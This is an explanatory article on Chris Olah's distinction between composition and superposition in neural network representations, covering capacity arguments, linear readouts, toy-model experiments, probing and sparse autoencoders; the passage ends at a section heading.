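# Chris Olah's distinction between composition and superposition in distributed representations

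## What does "distributed representation" mean, and why did Olah want to divide it?

In a distributed representation, several neurons jointly encode one thing, or one neuron helps to encode several. Neuroscientists apply the idea to brains, and connectionists, who model thinking with networks of simple units, made it a mark of their approach in the 1980s. In *Distributed Representations* (2023), an informal note from the AI company Anthropic, Chris Olah argued that the term covers two different strategies. Composition represents an object by combining independent properties, such as "green" and "square". Superposition gives properties overlapping patterns, so that a group of neurons can represent more properties than it has neurons. Olah thinks the two strategies compete for the same capacity, although a network can use some of each.

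An artificial neuron takes a weighted sum of its inputs and usually passes the sum through a simple nonlinear function, for example one that turns negative values into zero. For each input to the network, the outputs of a layer's neurons form a list of numbers called the layer's activation vector. A layer of 1,000 neurons has a vector with 1,000 entries, which we can picture as a point in a space with 1,000 axes, one per neuron. Bau (2024) points out in *Geometry of Distributed Representations* that in a plain feedforward network, this vector fully determines what all later layers receive. Any information about the input that those layers use must therefore be encoded in the vector.

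Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to recover the algorithm inside a trained network from numbers like these. They describe it in terms of features, which are properties of the input that the network represents and uses, such as "green" or "dog snout". There is no settled test for which properties qualify. In *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), the Anthropic paper that Olah's note follows up, Elhage, Hume and colleagues considered three definitions of a feature: any function of the input, any property that humans can understand, or any property to which a large enough network would reliably give its own neuron. They wrote with the third in mind and admitted that it is slightly circular.

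Much of this research also assumes that each feature corresponds to a direction in the space of activations. If W₁ is the pattern of neuron outputs for "green", W₂ is the pattern for "square", and x₁ and x₂ measure how strongly each is present, then the activation vector for a green square is x₁W₁ + x₂W₂. The best-known example comes from word embeddings, the vectors that language software assigns to words. Subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "king" and adding the one for "woman" gives a vector close to "queen". Directions are convenient because a later neuron can detect a feature with a linear readout, which compares a weighted sum of neuron outputs with a threshold. A neuron that responds only to green is the special case where the direction for green lies along that neuron's axis.

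### Local and distributed codes

Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart drew the older contrast in *Distributed Representations*, a 1986 book chapter that shares its main title with Olah's note. They called a representation local if it uses one unit for each entity. In a distributed representation, each entity is a pattern of activity over many units, and each unit takes part in the patterns of many entities. This contrast does not depend on directions. Hinton and his coauthors claimed several benefits for distributed representations.

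Distributed representations allow recall from partial cues. Someone who hears "actor, intelligent, politician" can often think of a name, even if part of the description is wrong. In a distributed memory, the cue activates part of a pattern, and the connections between units fill in the rest.

Another is generalization. When a network learns that chimpanzees like onions, the connections leading out of the active units change. The pattern for gorillas shares many of those units, so what the network predicts about gorillas changes too. If it then learns that gibbons and orangutans dislike onions, it can correct its predictions and link the taste to chimpanzees alone. Hinton and colleagues say this requires each ape's pattern to have one part shared by all apes and another that distinguishes it from the others. A local code has no such overlap, so it needs an extra mechanism to generalize.

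New concepts are also easier to add in a distributed scheme. A local scheme needs a spare unit that already has the right connections. In a network of a million units, each connected at random to ten thousand others, the chance that even one unit connects to all six units in a particular set is about one in a million. A distributed scheme can add a concept just by adjusting existing connections until a new pattern becomes stable.

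Then there is economy, for which Hinton and colleagues gave some arithmetic. They imagined a network that maps written words to elements of meaning through a middle layer, where each unit responds to a whole set of words. An active middle unit supports every element of meaning that belongs to any word in its set, and an element switches on only if all the active middle units support it. The correct elements always pass. A wrong one passes only by accident, with probability

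(1 − (1 − p)^(w−1))^u

where u is the number of active middle units, w is the number of words that each of them serves, and p is the share of words whose meaning includes that element. With 20 active units, 101 words per unit and p at 1%, a wrong element gets through about once in nine thousand tries. With p at 10% it gets through nearly every time. So the layer can manage with considerably fewer units than there are words, but only while each element of meaning is rare.

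They found the same condition in what they call coarse coding, where overlapping round zones cover a space, each zone has its own unit, and a point is encoded by the set of zones it falls in. Accuracy is proportional to n·r^(k−1), for n zones of radius r in k dimensions. In six dimensions, doubling the radius therefore makes the code 32 times as accurate, even though each unit is less precise. But if many points are present at once, most zones contain at least one, and the code no longer distinguishes one arrangement from another.

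Damage also does less harm to a distributed representation. Hinton and colleagues trained a small network on 20 words and found that removing single units from its middle layer didn't erase any word. In 10,000 tests the network failed 140 times, and 83 of those failures produced exactly the meaning of another word.

In 1989 the neuroscientist Simon Thorpe drew up four example codes for coloured shapes, ranging from "local" to "high-distributed", which Olah used in the 2023 note. Olah writes that people might traditionally place such codes on a single scale from less to more distributed.

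### Polysemantic neurons and the superposition hypothesis

Anthropic's researchers approached the subject differently, by looking at what individual neurons respond to. In some networks, single neurons are easy to interpret, such as the curve detectors in the early layers of the image classifier InceptionV1. Interpretability researchers call a neuron monosemantic if it responds to one thing and polysemantic if it responds to several apparently unrelated things. Elhage and colleagues wrote in 2022 that monosemantic neurons seemed rare in large language models.

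Their explanation is the superposition hypothesis. A network may benefit from representing many more features than it has neurons. In a space of n dimensions, only n directions can be exactly perpendicular, but the number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with n. A network can therefore represent each feature with its own direction, though any active feature will then also register as faint activity in others. This interference does little harm when features are sparse (absent from most inputs), since few are then active together. Because there are more features than neurons, they cannot all line up with single neurons, so some neurons must be polysemantic. Elhage and colleagues trained small networks that behave this way.

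Olah reports that people kept asking Anthropic how superposition relates to distributed representation. The question is understandable. Under the 1986 definition, each unit takes part in representing many entities, which is also a fair description of a polysemantic neuron, so superposition could seem to be just a new name for distributed representation.

Elhage and colleagues had already noted briefly, in their section on related work, that "distributed representation" seems to mean different things. Their example has sixteen items, made from four shapes and four colours. A local code has one neuron for each item, such as "red triangle" or "red square". The code becomes more distributed if it represents shape and colour separately, with four neurons for each, which they called "decomposability". It also becomes more distributed if it packs the items into fewer neurons, for instance by numbering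 all sixteen in binary on four neurons, which they called "superposition". Olah's note expands that passage, replaces "decomposability" with "composition", and focuses on how the two compete.

### The note and earlier work

Anthropic published the note on May 4, 2023, in its interpretability researchers' online series. Olah asked readers to treat it like a blog post or ideas shared informally by a colleague, and warned that "mistakes are very possible". The note contains no experiments. Olah thought it very possible that someone in neuroscience or connectionism had already drawn the distinction, and asked readers for references.

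Researchers had been dissatisfied with the vocabulary before Olah. Spratling (2005), in *Local versus distributed*, called the two terms a poor description of neural coding strategies and asked for a better taxonomy. The philosopher Tim van Gelder noted in a doctoral thesis, *Distributed Representation* (1989), how diverse the existing characterizations were, and proposed that the essence of distribution is "semantic superposition", where one set of resources represents many contents at once.

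Van Gelder's "superposition" is broader than Olah's. LibreTexts' *Local versus Distributed Representations*, a textbook chapter on van Gelder's later work, gives the example of a network that represents concepts as sets of features. The chapter counts this as superposition because one feature helps to represent many concepts. Olah would call it composition, and if each feature has its own neuron, it involves no superposition in his sense. Van Gelder noticed the confusion decades before Olah, but he resolved it by choosing a single defining property that covers both composition and superposition, which Olah wanted to separate.

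### A rotated code

Olah also mentions a third sense in which a code can be distributed, but calls it trivial and doesn't discuss it further. It still matters because it shows that neurons can be unreadable for reasons unrelated to superposition.

Suppose two neurons, A and B, represent two features, "green" and "square". Green produces the outputs (0.8, 0.6) and square produces (−0.6, 0.8), so a green square produces their sum, (0.2, 1.4). Both neurons respond to both features, so neither represents a single feature. But 0.8A + 0.6B equals 1 whenever green is present and 0 when only square is, and −0.6A + 0.8B equals 1 whenever square is present and 0 when only green is. The two features don't interfere because they lie at right angles in a two-dimensional space. Rotating the axes by about 37 degrees gives the ordinary code with one neuron per feature.

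If the next step is purely linear, its weights can undo the rotation and the network computes exactly the same thing, so the unrotated version has no advantage. If each neuron's value instead passes through a function that sets negative values to zero, the −0.6 becomes zero and the readout for green starts to respond to squares. A nonlinearity that acts on each neuron separately creates what Elhage and colleagues call a privileged basis, which encourages features to line up with single neurons but doesn't guarantee it.

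Olah leaves this case out because rotation doesn't change the underlying geometry and because it can't be demonstrated with the on-or-off neurons his note uses. With two such neurons, the only patterns at right angles are (1, 0) and (0, 1), which is the unrotated code. The case still matters to anyone who studies neurons one at a time, because it shows that polysemantic neurons alone do not establish superposition. As Elhage and colleagues had explained, every neuron can take part in representing every input even when the network has no more features than dimensions.

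### Why the distinction mattered to Olah

Olah argues that composition and superposition differ in how they generalize and in what a linear readout can extract from them, and that there is a trade-off between them. The practical reason for the distinction is the curse of dimensionality: the number of possible states grows exponentially with the size of the system. Thirty yes-or-no features can combine in 2³⁰ ways, a little over a billion, which is too many to inspect one by one. But if the representation splits into thirty independent features, and each keeps its meaning whatever the others are doing, a researcher has only thirty things to understand. Composition makes this possible. It isn't possible when every pattern stands for an unrelated object, because there are no independent features to separate.

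Superposition matters to the same project because it makes the features hard to find. When each feature has its own neuron, researchers can list the features by listing the neurons, but when features overlap, they have to discover the directions by some other means, without knowing in advance how many there are. Elhage and colleagues hoped that a complete list would eventually support claims about safety, for example that a model will never deliberately deceive anyone. They hoped to do this by showing that features for deception play no part in particular computations. They did not expect to find that the model had no such features, since a model that represents the world will probably represent deception too.

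Olah complains that people sometimes credit distributed representations with two benefits at once, generalizing to cases unlike those in training and representing more features than there are neurons. In his view, the first benefit comes from composition and the second from superposition, so a representation that gains more of one benefit tends to lose some of the other.

The 1986 chapter describes both benefits under one name. In its ape example, what is learned about one ape generalizes to others because their patterns share a meaningful part, while its word network saves units by letting unrelated words overlap. Hinton and colleagues saw the tension, noting that generalization is harmful when the stored items are unrelated, in which case it is called interference. Perpendicular patterns would prevent interference, but they would also prevent generalization.

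Olah does not accuse them, or anyone else, of the confusion. He mentions Thorpe for the example codes and Tomas Mikolov's word embeddings as a classic case of composition, but he doesn't survey or criticise named research agendas or say who makes the double claim. Elhage and colleagues were only a little more specific in the 2022 paper. They suspected that in some influential early work in deep learning, "distributed representation" meant only the separate representation of independent features, while other authors had something like superposition in mind. Anyone who argues that a particular line of interpretability research overlooked composition is going beyond what Olah wrote.

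## How do composition and superposition differ, and why do they compete?

The four codes that Olah borrowed from Thorpe all represent the same sixteen objects, one for each combination of four colours and four shapes. Suppose the colours are green, red, black and white, and the shapes are square, circle, triangle and star. Suppose also that each neuron is either on (1) or off (0).

Three of Thorpe's codes work like those in the example from Elhage and colleagues. The local code needs 16 neurons, and the "semi-local" code needs eight, four for colour and four for shape. The "high-distributed" code, which Olah calls dense, needs only four, because four on-off neurons have exactly 16 patterns.

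The remaining code is "semi-distributed". In Olah's example, neurons A and B together mean green, and D and E together mean square. The following illustrative six-neuron codebook fits that description, though Thorpe's own patterns may differ.

| Pattern | Colour (neurons A, B, C) | Shape (neurons D, E, F) |
|---|---|---|
| 110 | green | square |
| 101 | red | circle |
| 011 | black | triangle |
| 111 | white | star |

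Going by the number of neurons, the codes form a single scale from 16 down to 4. Olah places them on two axes instead.

| Code | Neurons | Features | Composition | Superposition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local | 16 | 16 objects | no | no |
| Semi-local | 8 | 4 colours, 4 shapes | yes | no |
| Semi-distributed | 6 | 4 colours, 4 shapes | yes | yes |
| High-distributed (dense) | 4 | 16 objects | no | yes |

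The semi-local code saves neurons by changing the features, while the dense code keeps the sixteen objects as its features.

### What a linear readout can select

With the local code, a neuron in the next layer can use a linear readout to respond to any of the 2¹⁶ = 65,536 possible sets of objects and ignore the rest, by giving weight 1 to the objects in the set and 0 to the others. Olah's example is a neuron that fires for black circles and white triangles, but not for black triangles or white circles.

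No linear readout of the semi-local code can do that. An object's score there is the weight of its colour plus the weight of its shape, so

score(black circle) + score(white triangle) = score(black triangle) + score(white circle),

since both sides add up the same four weights. If both objects on the left score above the threshold, their total is more than twice the threshold. If both on the right score at or below it, their total is at most twice the threshold. The totals are equal, so this is impossible. The readout can still select "green", "green squares" or "anything green or square", and a full count gives 6,902 selectable sets out of the 65,536.

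The same restriction makes the code generalize. A neuron that has learned a weight for green from squares and circles applies it to green stars too, even if none appeared in training.

The six-neuron code can select exactly the same 6,902 sets. Its four colour patterns don't lie in one plane, so weights on A, B and C can give each colour any score. For instance, A + B − C equals 2 for green, 1 for white and 0 for red and black. As long as the network is shown one object at a time, the code uses two fewer neurons without losing any linear selectability.

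Properties are much harder to read out linearly from the dense code. Its sixteen patterns are the corners of a four-dimensional cube, and each colour corresponds to four corners. A linear readout can select a colour only if a flat cut separates its four corners from the other twelve. This is possible for only 88 of the 1,820 ways to choose four corners: the 24 square faces, and the 64 sets made of a corner and three of its four neighbours. If objects get their patterns at random, each colour therefore has about a 5% chance of being selectable, and the expected number of selectable properties among all eight colours and shapes is 0.39. Most random assignments leave none of them selectable.

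Using two of the four neurons to encode the colour and the other two to encode the shape avoids this. Each colour is then a square face of the cube, so a linear readout can select every individual colour and every individual shape, even though the code still has only four neurons and no unused patterns. Some pairs of colours cannot be selected, however. If green is 11 and red is 00, no linear readout can select "green or red" and reject the colours at 10 and 01, by the same argument from equal sums.

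Olah's wording allows for this, since he says only that one can't "generically" select most colours or shapes from a dense code. But the example also makes it less clear which label applies. The code is in superposition if the features are the colours and shapes, since it then holds eight features on four neurons, but it is pure composition if the features are the four bits. The binary numbering that Elhage and colleagues gave as an example of superposition has the same structure if the objects are numbered colour by colour.

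### Two objects at once

The codes differ again when the network must represent two objects together. Suppose a neuron is on whenever either object would switch it on. In the local code, a red circle and a green square each activate their own neuron, so the pattern is unambiguous. In the semi-local code, they activate "red", "green", "circle" and "square", which is also the pattern for a red square and a green circle. The activations show which properties are present but not which belong together.

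Psychologists call this ambiguity the "superposition catastrophe". Jeffrey Bowers and coauthors argued in 2014 that networks learn highly selective units to overcome it. "Superposition" there means laying one pattern over another. The semi-local code has this ambiguity even though it has no superposition in Olah's sense.

The problem is worse in the six-neuron code. The green square is 110110 and the red circle is 101101, and together they give 111111, the pattern for a white star. The dense code has no unused patterns, so any blend of two objects is also the pattern for a single object. Both codes save neurons by relying on certain things never occurring together.

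### The capacity argument

A group of m on-off neurons has 2ᵐ possible patterns. If n features can occur in any combination, each of the 2ⁿ combinations needs its own pattern, so n can be no greater than m. If the features never occur together, each needs only one pattern, and up to 2ᵐ of them fit. Thirty neurons can therefore represent thirty freely combining features or about a billion mutually exclusive ones. Composition and superposition compete, in Olah's sense, because both use the same limited set of patterns.

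Olah adds that retrieving items from such a packed code requires a nonlinearity. A threshold is enough for a single item. If the neurons that are on in its pattern have weight +1 and those that are off have weight −1, the item scores at least one point more than any other. Groups of items are harder to retrieve, as with the hidden colours in the dense code.

Most features fall between combining freely and being mutually exclusive. Olah describes the combinations that rarely or never occur as "holes", which the network can use to store other features. If at most five of 1,000 features are active at once, there are about 8.3 trillion possible combinations. 43 on-off neurons have about 8.8 trillion patterns, enough to give each combination its own. If the features could combine freely, this would take 1,000 neurons.

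### Why counting isn't enough

The count only guarantees that each combination can have its own pattern. A code could assign patterns to all 8.3 trillion combinations at random, and checking whether one feature was present might then require an enormous lookup table. Features need to be arranged so that a later layer can use them, and the usual assumption is again that each has its own direction.

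Compressed sensing, the branch of mathematics that studies how to recover sparse vectors from few measurements, applies to superposition. If at most k of n features are active, a width proportional to k·log(n/k) is enough to recover them. But the recovery procedure finds the feature values with the smallest total absolute value among all those that could have produced the activation vector, and a single neuron can't carry out that search.

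*How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, 2026) shows that for a linear readout to work for every combination of k active features, the width must grow almost as fast as k². The upper bound on this width is proportional to k²·log n and the lower bound to (k²/log k)·log(n/k). The lower bound also holds for yes-or-no features read with a threshold, and adding a bias and a ReLU (the function that turns negative values into zero) to the readout doesn't reduce it.

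The upper bound comes from choosing directions at random. In a wide enough layer, every pair overlaps by less than ε/k, so k active features together change any readout by less than ε. The lower bound is harder to prove because features may have different directions for writing and reading. Garg and colleagues show that in a layer that is too narrow, every large group of features contains a pair that interferes by more than ε/k. Some readout therefore has this much interference from at least 2k features. At least k of them shift the readout in the same direction, so the error exceeds ε when those k are active together.

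For a million features with at most five active, their random construction works with about 5,500 neurons, far fewer than one per feature, though counting alone would require only 93. For 1,000 features, the same construction needs about 2,800 neurons, which is worse than giving each feature its own. Better codes may exist at that size, but the favourable growth rate is a poor guide to small cases.

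The k² comes from requiring the readout to work even in the worst case. Random directions in m dimensions typically overlap by about 1/√m. If k of these overlaps all have the same sign, they add up to k/√m, but if their signs are mixed, they mostly cancel and leave about √k/√m. Keeping the total small therefore takes a width proportional to k² in the worst case and to k in the typical one. *High-probability guarantees for linear accessibility in feature superposition* (2026) derives the linear rate for readouts that only have to succeed with high probability. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues, 2026) finds a similar gap for yes-or-no features read through a ReLU. With d neurons, recovery works for up to roughly √d active features in the worst case if the directions are well chosen, and for roughly d/log n when the active features are random.

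The appropriate standard depends on how much composition the network needs. Success on typical inputs may be enough for features that usually appear in familiar combinations. But *High-probability guarantees for linear accessibility in feature superposition* points out that compositional reasoning may also require unusual combinations, such as "Christmas in July". A high-probability guarantee permits some failures, which would be a problem if they occurred on such combinations.

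### Do trained networks make this trade?

These results concern which codes exist, whereas Elhage and colleagues studied which ones networks learn in training. In their basic experiment, each of n features is zero with a fixed probability and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. A small network compresses the features into m numbers and is trained to reconstruct them from those numbers through a ReLU, with errors on more important features counting for more.

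When the features were not sparse, the network with 20 features and five hidden dimensions represented the five most important features in perpendicular directions and did not represent the other fifteen. As the features became sparser, it began to store extra features in opposite pairs, starting with the less important ones. At high sparsity, all the features it represented were in superposition. A network with 80 features and 20 hidden dimensions behaved similarly.

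In the smallest case, a network can store two features in one dimension by representing one as a positive number and the other as a negative number. The sign identifies a feature that is present alone, but when both are present at full strength, they cancel to zero and the network can recover neither. The network can therefore represent a second feature, but it loses the combination of the two. Trained networks switched abruptly to this arrangement as sparsity increased.

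The experiments that changed which features occur together come closest to a direct test of the competition. With two pairs of features in two dimensions, features that always appeared together got perpendicular directions, and features that never appeared together got opposite ones. In a larger network, with two bundles of ten features and ten dimensions, the features within each bundle were almost perpendicular, and the overlap was between the bundles. We would expect this from Olah's argument, since the network keeps features distinct when they have to be combined and lets others overlap. It also suggests that superposition depends on more than how rare the features are. In Thorpe's example, each colour appears on a quarter of the objects, so none is rare, but the colours can still share neurons because no object has more than one.

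A version with ten features and five ReLU neurons in the hidden layer produced something like the semi-distributed code. At the highest sparsity, each feature corresponded to one of the ten possible pairs of neurons. This was the best of 1,000 training runs, so it is better evidence about the best solution than about what a typical run produces.

Guo, Liu and Gore (2026), in *Emergent Phases of Superposition*, repeated the basic experiment with 10,000 equally important features, about 50 of them active at a time. Narrow networks represented some features well and ignored the rest, although the features were statistically identical. Above a critical width, networks represented all of them. With k now the average number of active features, the critical width grew in proportion to k·log(n/k), as in compressed sensing. Even the narrow networks represented more features than they had dimensions,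 so a network can be in superposition and still leave features out.

Elhage and colleagues noted that exponential capacity also requires the number of active features to stay small as the total grows. If every feature is active 1% of the time, doubling the number of features doubles the average number active at once. The number of features that fit is then only proportional to the width, although the ratio can be large when features are very rare.

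All of these networks were trained only to copy artificial features. Their behaviour supports the trade-off as an account of training on sparse features, but we can't infer from it how sparse a language model's features are.

### From on-off neurons to real ones

Olah's capacity argument counts the patterns that on-off neurons can form. In practice, artificial neurons have graded outputs, and one neuron can hold many yes-or-no features if its output is precise enough. For example, if three features add 1, 2 and 4 to a neuron's output, each of their eight combinations gives a different total between 0 and 7. The limit of one freely varying feature per neuron therefore doesn't apply to storage in graded neurons.

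The claim still holds for linear readouts. In this example a threshold can detect the feature worth 4, but detecting the feature worth 1 means telling odd totals from even ones, which a single threshold can't do. More generally, each threshold cuts the space of activations in two. Three lines divide a plane into at most seven regions, but three features that vary independently need eight. In m dimensions, n cuts can produce all 2ⁿ regions only if n is at most m. This limit applies no matter how precise the neurons are or how the network encodes the features.

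A similar limit applies to features that vary in strength. Ivanitskiy and colleagues give the example of red, green and blue as three directions in a plane, 120 degrees apart. Equal amounts of all three cancel out, so a dark red (one third red, with no green or blue) is at the same point as a salmon pink (full red, with two thirds each of green and blue). If each colour can mix at most two of the three, every point represents only one colour, but the network can no longer represent salmon pink or white.

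Graded values also make it more important to say what counts as a readout. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) report in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* that when two sparse features are stored in one dimension, a ReLU readout recovers nearly all the variance of both as they become rarer, while the best linear readout explains only half. This is compatible with the finding by Garg and colleagues that a ReLU barely helps, because Garg and colleagues require the readout to succeed on every combination of features, whereas very rare collisions hardly affect average error.

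Noise is a bigger problem for the dense code than for the local code. The dense code's readout for a single item has weights of +1 and −1. When scaled to the same overall size as a readout of one neuron in the local code, it separates the item from the nearest other item by only 1/√m. With 100 neurons, this gap is a tenth of the local code's, so noise too small to cause errors in the local code could easily exceed it. The figure of 2ᵐ items therefore depends on the neurons having very little noise.

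Hänni, Mendel and colleagues (2024) show in *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* why small gaps also matter for computation. They distinguish two standards for reading a feature. Under the weaker one, some threshold separates inputs with the feature from inputs without it, perhaps by a tiny margin. The next layer may then be unable to make "both features are present" linearly readable, even when each feature is readable separately. Under the stricter one, a readout recovers the feature to within a fixed error on every input. If that error is small, two ordinary neurons can make "both features are present" linearly readable. Sparse features with nearly perpendicular directions can meet the stricter standard, so they are a better model of superposition in real networks than a code that uses every on-off pattern.

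## Which ways of taking a network apart can work under each?

Olah doesn't say in his note which research methods suit each code, but the properties he describes imply roughly the following matches.

| How a layer represents things | What could recover the features |
|---|---|
| Local code | Reading single neurons |
| Composition, one neuron per feature | Reading single neurons |
| Composition, rotated away from the neurons | Finding the rotation, then reading the new axes |
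| Sparse composition in superposition | Learning a list of directions longer than the list of neurons |
| Dense code of unrelated items | No linear method |

The right rotation can be hard to find. If "green" and "square" are each independently present in half of all inputs, the activations of the two neurons that respond to both features vary equally in every direction. Principal component analysis looks for the directions of greatest variance, so it can't identify the right axes. Independent component analysis can, because the two coordinates are statistically independent only along those axes.

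Rotation is not enough to separate features in superposition, because rotating m axes still gives m axes and there are more than m features. Researchers instead use dictionary learning, which looks for a longer list of directions, called a dictionary, so that each activation vector is a sum of just a few of them. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2023), from the same month as Olah's note, called this the "top contender" for getting features out of superposition, but raised the problem of how to choose the dictionary's length. A dictionary that is too short misses features, and one that is too long may split a real feature into several. The team proposed choosing the dictionary that takes the least information to store, counting both the directions and the activations. This method found the correct number of features in artificial data with 32 dimensions, but the team had not yet shown that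 it works on a real network.

A dense code of unrelated items has no shared parts for any of these methods to find. A linear readout can still detect a single item, but only if the researcher already knows which one to look for.

### What a successful probe shows

A researcher trains a linear probe by picking a property, collecting activation vectors for inputs with and without it, and fitting a linear readout that separates them. Olah uses the local code to warn about this method. A probe for "red" can give weight 1 to the four neurons for red objects and 0 to the other twelve, and it will never make a mistake. But Olah doesn't think we should say this code has a "red" feature, because nothing in the code groups the red objects together until the probe adds up their neurons.

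A probe on the local code would succeed for any set of objects, even one whose members have nothing in common. In the semi-local code, only about one set in ten is linearly readable, so a probe's success is more informative. A researcher who doesn't know the code can get some idea of how informative a success is by also training probes for arbitrary sets.

Evidence that the network uses the property would tell us more. We can look for it by changing the activations and observing the effect on later layers. For example, we can erase the probe's direction by removing the part of each activation vector that lies along it. In the semi-local code, this sets the "red" neuron to zero, so later layers no longer receive the information that a red square is red. In the local code, the neuron for red squares drops only from 1 to 0.75, while the other three red neurons go to −0.25. The probe's output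 is now zero, but a later neuron that detects red squares with a threshold of 0.5 still fires, so the network didn't depend on the direction the probe used to read "red".

Wattenberg and Viégas (2024), in *Relational Composition in Neural Networks*, describe another way that a direction could predict a behaviour without controlling it. A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. If a layer adds to each token's vector a transformed copy of the previous token's vector, toxicity has one direction for the current token and another for the previous one. A probe trained only on text with harmless final words would learn the direction for the previous token. That direction might predict toxic output well, but subtracting it could have little effect if the model relies more on the current token. Several groups had already reported that the best vector for predicting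 a behaviour differs from the best one for steering it. Wattenberg and Viégas offer this as a possible explanation but have not tested it.

### How a sparsity penalty can undo composition

Researchers usually learn dictionaries with a sparse autoencoder, or SAE, a second network trained to rebuild activation vectors. Its encoder computes the activations of a large number of units from the activation vector x:

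f = ReLU(W_enc·x + b_enc)

Its decoder then rebuilds the vector:

x̂ = W_dec·f + b_dec

Each column of W_dec is the direction that one unit adds. Training minimizes

‖x − x̂‖² + λ·Σfᵢ,

which is the reconstruction error plus a penalty on total activation. Researchers usually fix the length of each direction at 1, because the SAE could otherwise avoid the penalty by combining tiny activations with very long directions. Some newer SAEs drop the penalty and keep only a set number of the largest activations.

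This objective doesn't depend on how the network uses its features. Suppose the network represents "red" and "triangle" by directions of length 1 at right angles. An SAE with a unit for each uses two active units for a red triangle, and their activations add up to 2. A single "red triangle" unit, pointing halfway between the two directions, gives the same vector with an activation of √2, or about 1.41. Whether the objective limits the number of active units or their total activation, it favors the single unit.

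The drawback is that a hundred colours and a hundred shapes would need 10,000 conjunction units instead of 200 units, one for each colour and each shape. But a large SAE can have enough units for at least the common pairs, and a compositional code then looks like a local one to the researcher.

Anders, Neo and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse autoencoders find composed features in small toy models*, tested this with data inspired by Olah's coloured shapes. Each input had one of two x features and one of two y features, like a colour and a shape. A small network compressed the four features into two dimensions, with the x features as opposites on one axis and the y features as opposites on the other. They then trained SAEs on this two-dimensional representation. When the two active features always had equal strength, only one of five SAEs found any of the original features. When the strengths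 varied independently, the SAEs almost always learned pairs of features. Penalising similar directions during training didn't help.

A reader objected that the pairs were the natural features of this data. When the strengths are equal, every input lies along one of four diagonals, and each diagonal is one of the pairs. One author agreed that the dataset's features were not the ones they had intended.

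A short calculation supports the reader's view that the second dataset had the same problem. If the strengths are a and b, units along the original axes have a total activation of a + b, while units along the diagonals have a total of √2 times the larger of a and b. For strengths spread evenly between 0 and 1, these totals average 1 and about 0.94, so the diagonal units have slightly lower total activation on average.

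In a third experiment, 75% of the inputs contained only one feature. The penalty for a lone feature is √2 times as large when the SAE uses the diagonals instead of the original features. For an SAE with four units and perfect reconstruction, the original features therefore have the lower average penalty once lone features make up more than about 22% of inputs. At 75%, the SAEs found the original features more often, but not reliably. The penalty doesn't explain the remaining failures, so they probably came from training runs that got stuck. Another reader had noticed the same problem in the first experiment, where most SAEs didn't reach the best solution even by their own training objective.

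### Composed units in language models

Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, looked for composed units in real language models, mainly GPT-2 Small. They compared SAEs of 768 to 98,304 units by moving units from larger SAEs into smaller ones. Some of these units improved the reconstruction, which means the smaller SAE had been missing information. Others mostly duplicated information it already had, and some of these resembled several of its units at once, as a "blue square" unit would resemble both "blue" and "square".

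To take such units apart, the researchers trained a "meta-SAE" on the 49,152 directions that one SAE had learned. The meta-SAE had 2,304 units and used about four of them for each direction. It broke down a unit for "Einstein" into parts that included scientists, famous people, Germany and words beginning with E. As a check, the researchers gave the language model GPT-4o-mini descriptions of a unit's parts and asked which of five units the parts belonged to. Its answer was correct 73% of the time, compared with 20% expected by chance.

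The meta-SAE explained only 55% of the variance in the directions, and the remaining 45% could include whatever is specific to Einstein. GPT-2 itself also may not compute with the shared parts. Still, the result is evidence against treating each unit of a large SAE as a basic feature.

Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, tried to fix this by changing the training objective. In a Matryoshka SAE, named after the Russian nesting dolls, smaller dictionaries sit inside larger ones. The main version had 65,536 units, but the first 2,048 were also trained to reconstruct the activation vector on their own, as were the first 6,144, 14,336 and 30,720. A small dictionary can't have a unit for every combination, so this training encourages the early units to stay general, while later ones can add detail.

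The researchers compared the Matryoshka SAE with a standard SAE on Google's Gemma 2 2B, with an average of 40 active units per token. They measured absorption, where a general unit stops firing on cases that a more specific unit covers. For example, a unit for female words may stop responding to "Lily" once "Lily" has its own unit. The absorption rate was 0.05 for the Matryoshka SAE and 0.49 for the standard one. In a separate comparison, meta-SAEs explained 42% of the variance in the Matryoshka directions and 55% in the standard ones. The Matryoshka SAE explained slightly less of the variance in Gemma's activations (70% instead of 72%) and took about 50% longer to train.

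This is good evidence that nesting helps with general and specific categories. The evidence on independent properties, such as colour and shape, is less direct. It is mainly the lower overlap between directions, since the absorption test measured whether units track the first letter of a word. The Matryoshka SAEs also had no clear advantage on models trained on board games, where it was known which features of the board an SAE ought to find.

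### What a sum of features leaves out

When a compositional code represents two objects at once, even a perfect list of properties would not show which property belongs to which object. In an example from Wattenberg and Viégas, a duck sitting on a capybara and a capybara sitting on a duck have the same sum of features, so a network that distinguishes them must encode the relation in some other way. Wattenberg and Viégas surveyed possible mechanisms and worked out how each would affect dictionary learning.

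One is to transform each object's vector according to its role before adding them, so that the pair (x, y) becomes Ax + By for two fixed matrices A and B. Every feature then has one direction for each role. If the matrices are random rotations, these directions are nearly perpendicular, and 1,000 features appear in the dictionary as 2,000 entries. Wattenberg and Viégas call the duplicates "echo features". They also point out that this mechanism uses superposition to create composition. Composition and superposition can therefore work together, although twice as many directions have to share the space.

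A network could instead multiply the two vectors, so that every feature of one object combines with every feature of the other. With 1,000 features, there are a million possible products. Many of these, such as "inspiring architecture", would be too rare for an SAE to learn, even when both features are common.

Tokens that belong together might also carry matching tags, and there is some evidence for this in language models. If the tags differ from one text to the next, they have no fixed meaning, and a dictionary may miss them.

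Wattenberg and Viégas describe their arguments as conjectural, but the arguments affect how we should interpret conjunction units. If a network multiplies features together, a "red triangle" unit may accurately describe what it represents. We therefore can't tell from such a unit alone whether the network or the SAE's sparsity penalty created it.

Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak (2026), in *Beyond a Bag of Features*, tested a simpler prediction. If "yellow shovel" is just "yellow" plus "shovel", the SAE units active on the word "shovel" should stay active when "yellow" comes before it. Wide enough SAEs behaved this way on artificial data. But in language models, adding one to five adjectives typically switched off 20% to 60% of the noun's units. Matryoshka SAEs showed a similar pattern, so absorption is probably not the main cause. It's unclear how much of the change comes from the SAEs and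 how much from the models, which may represent a shovel differently when "yellow" comes before the word.

### Do the effects add up, and are the parts basic?

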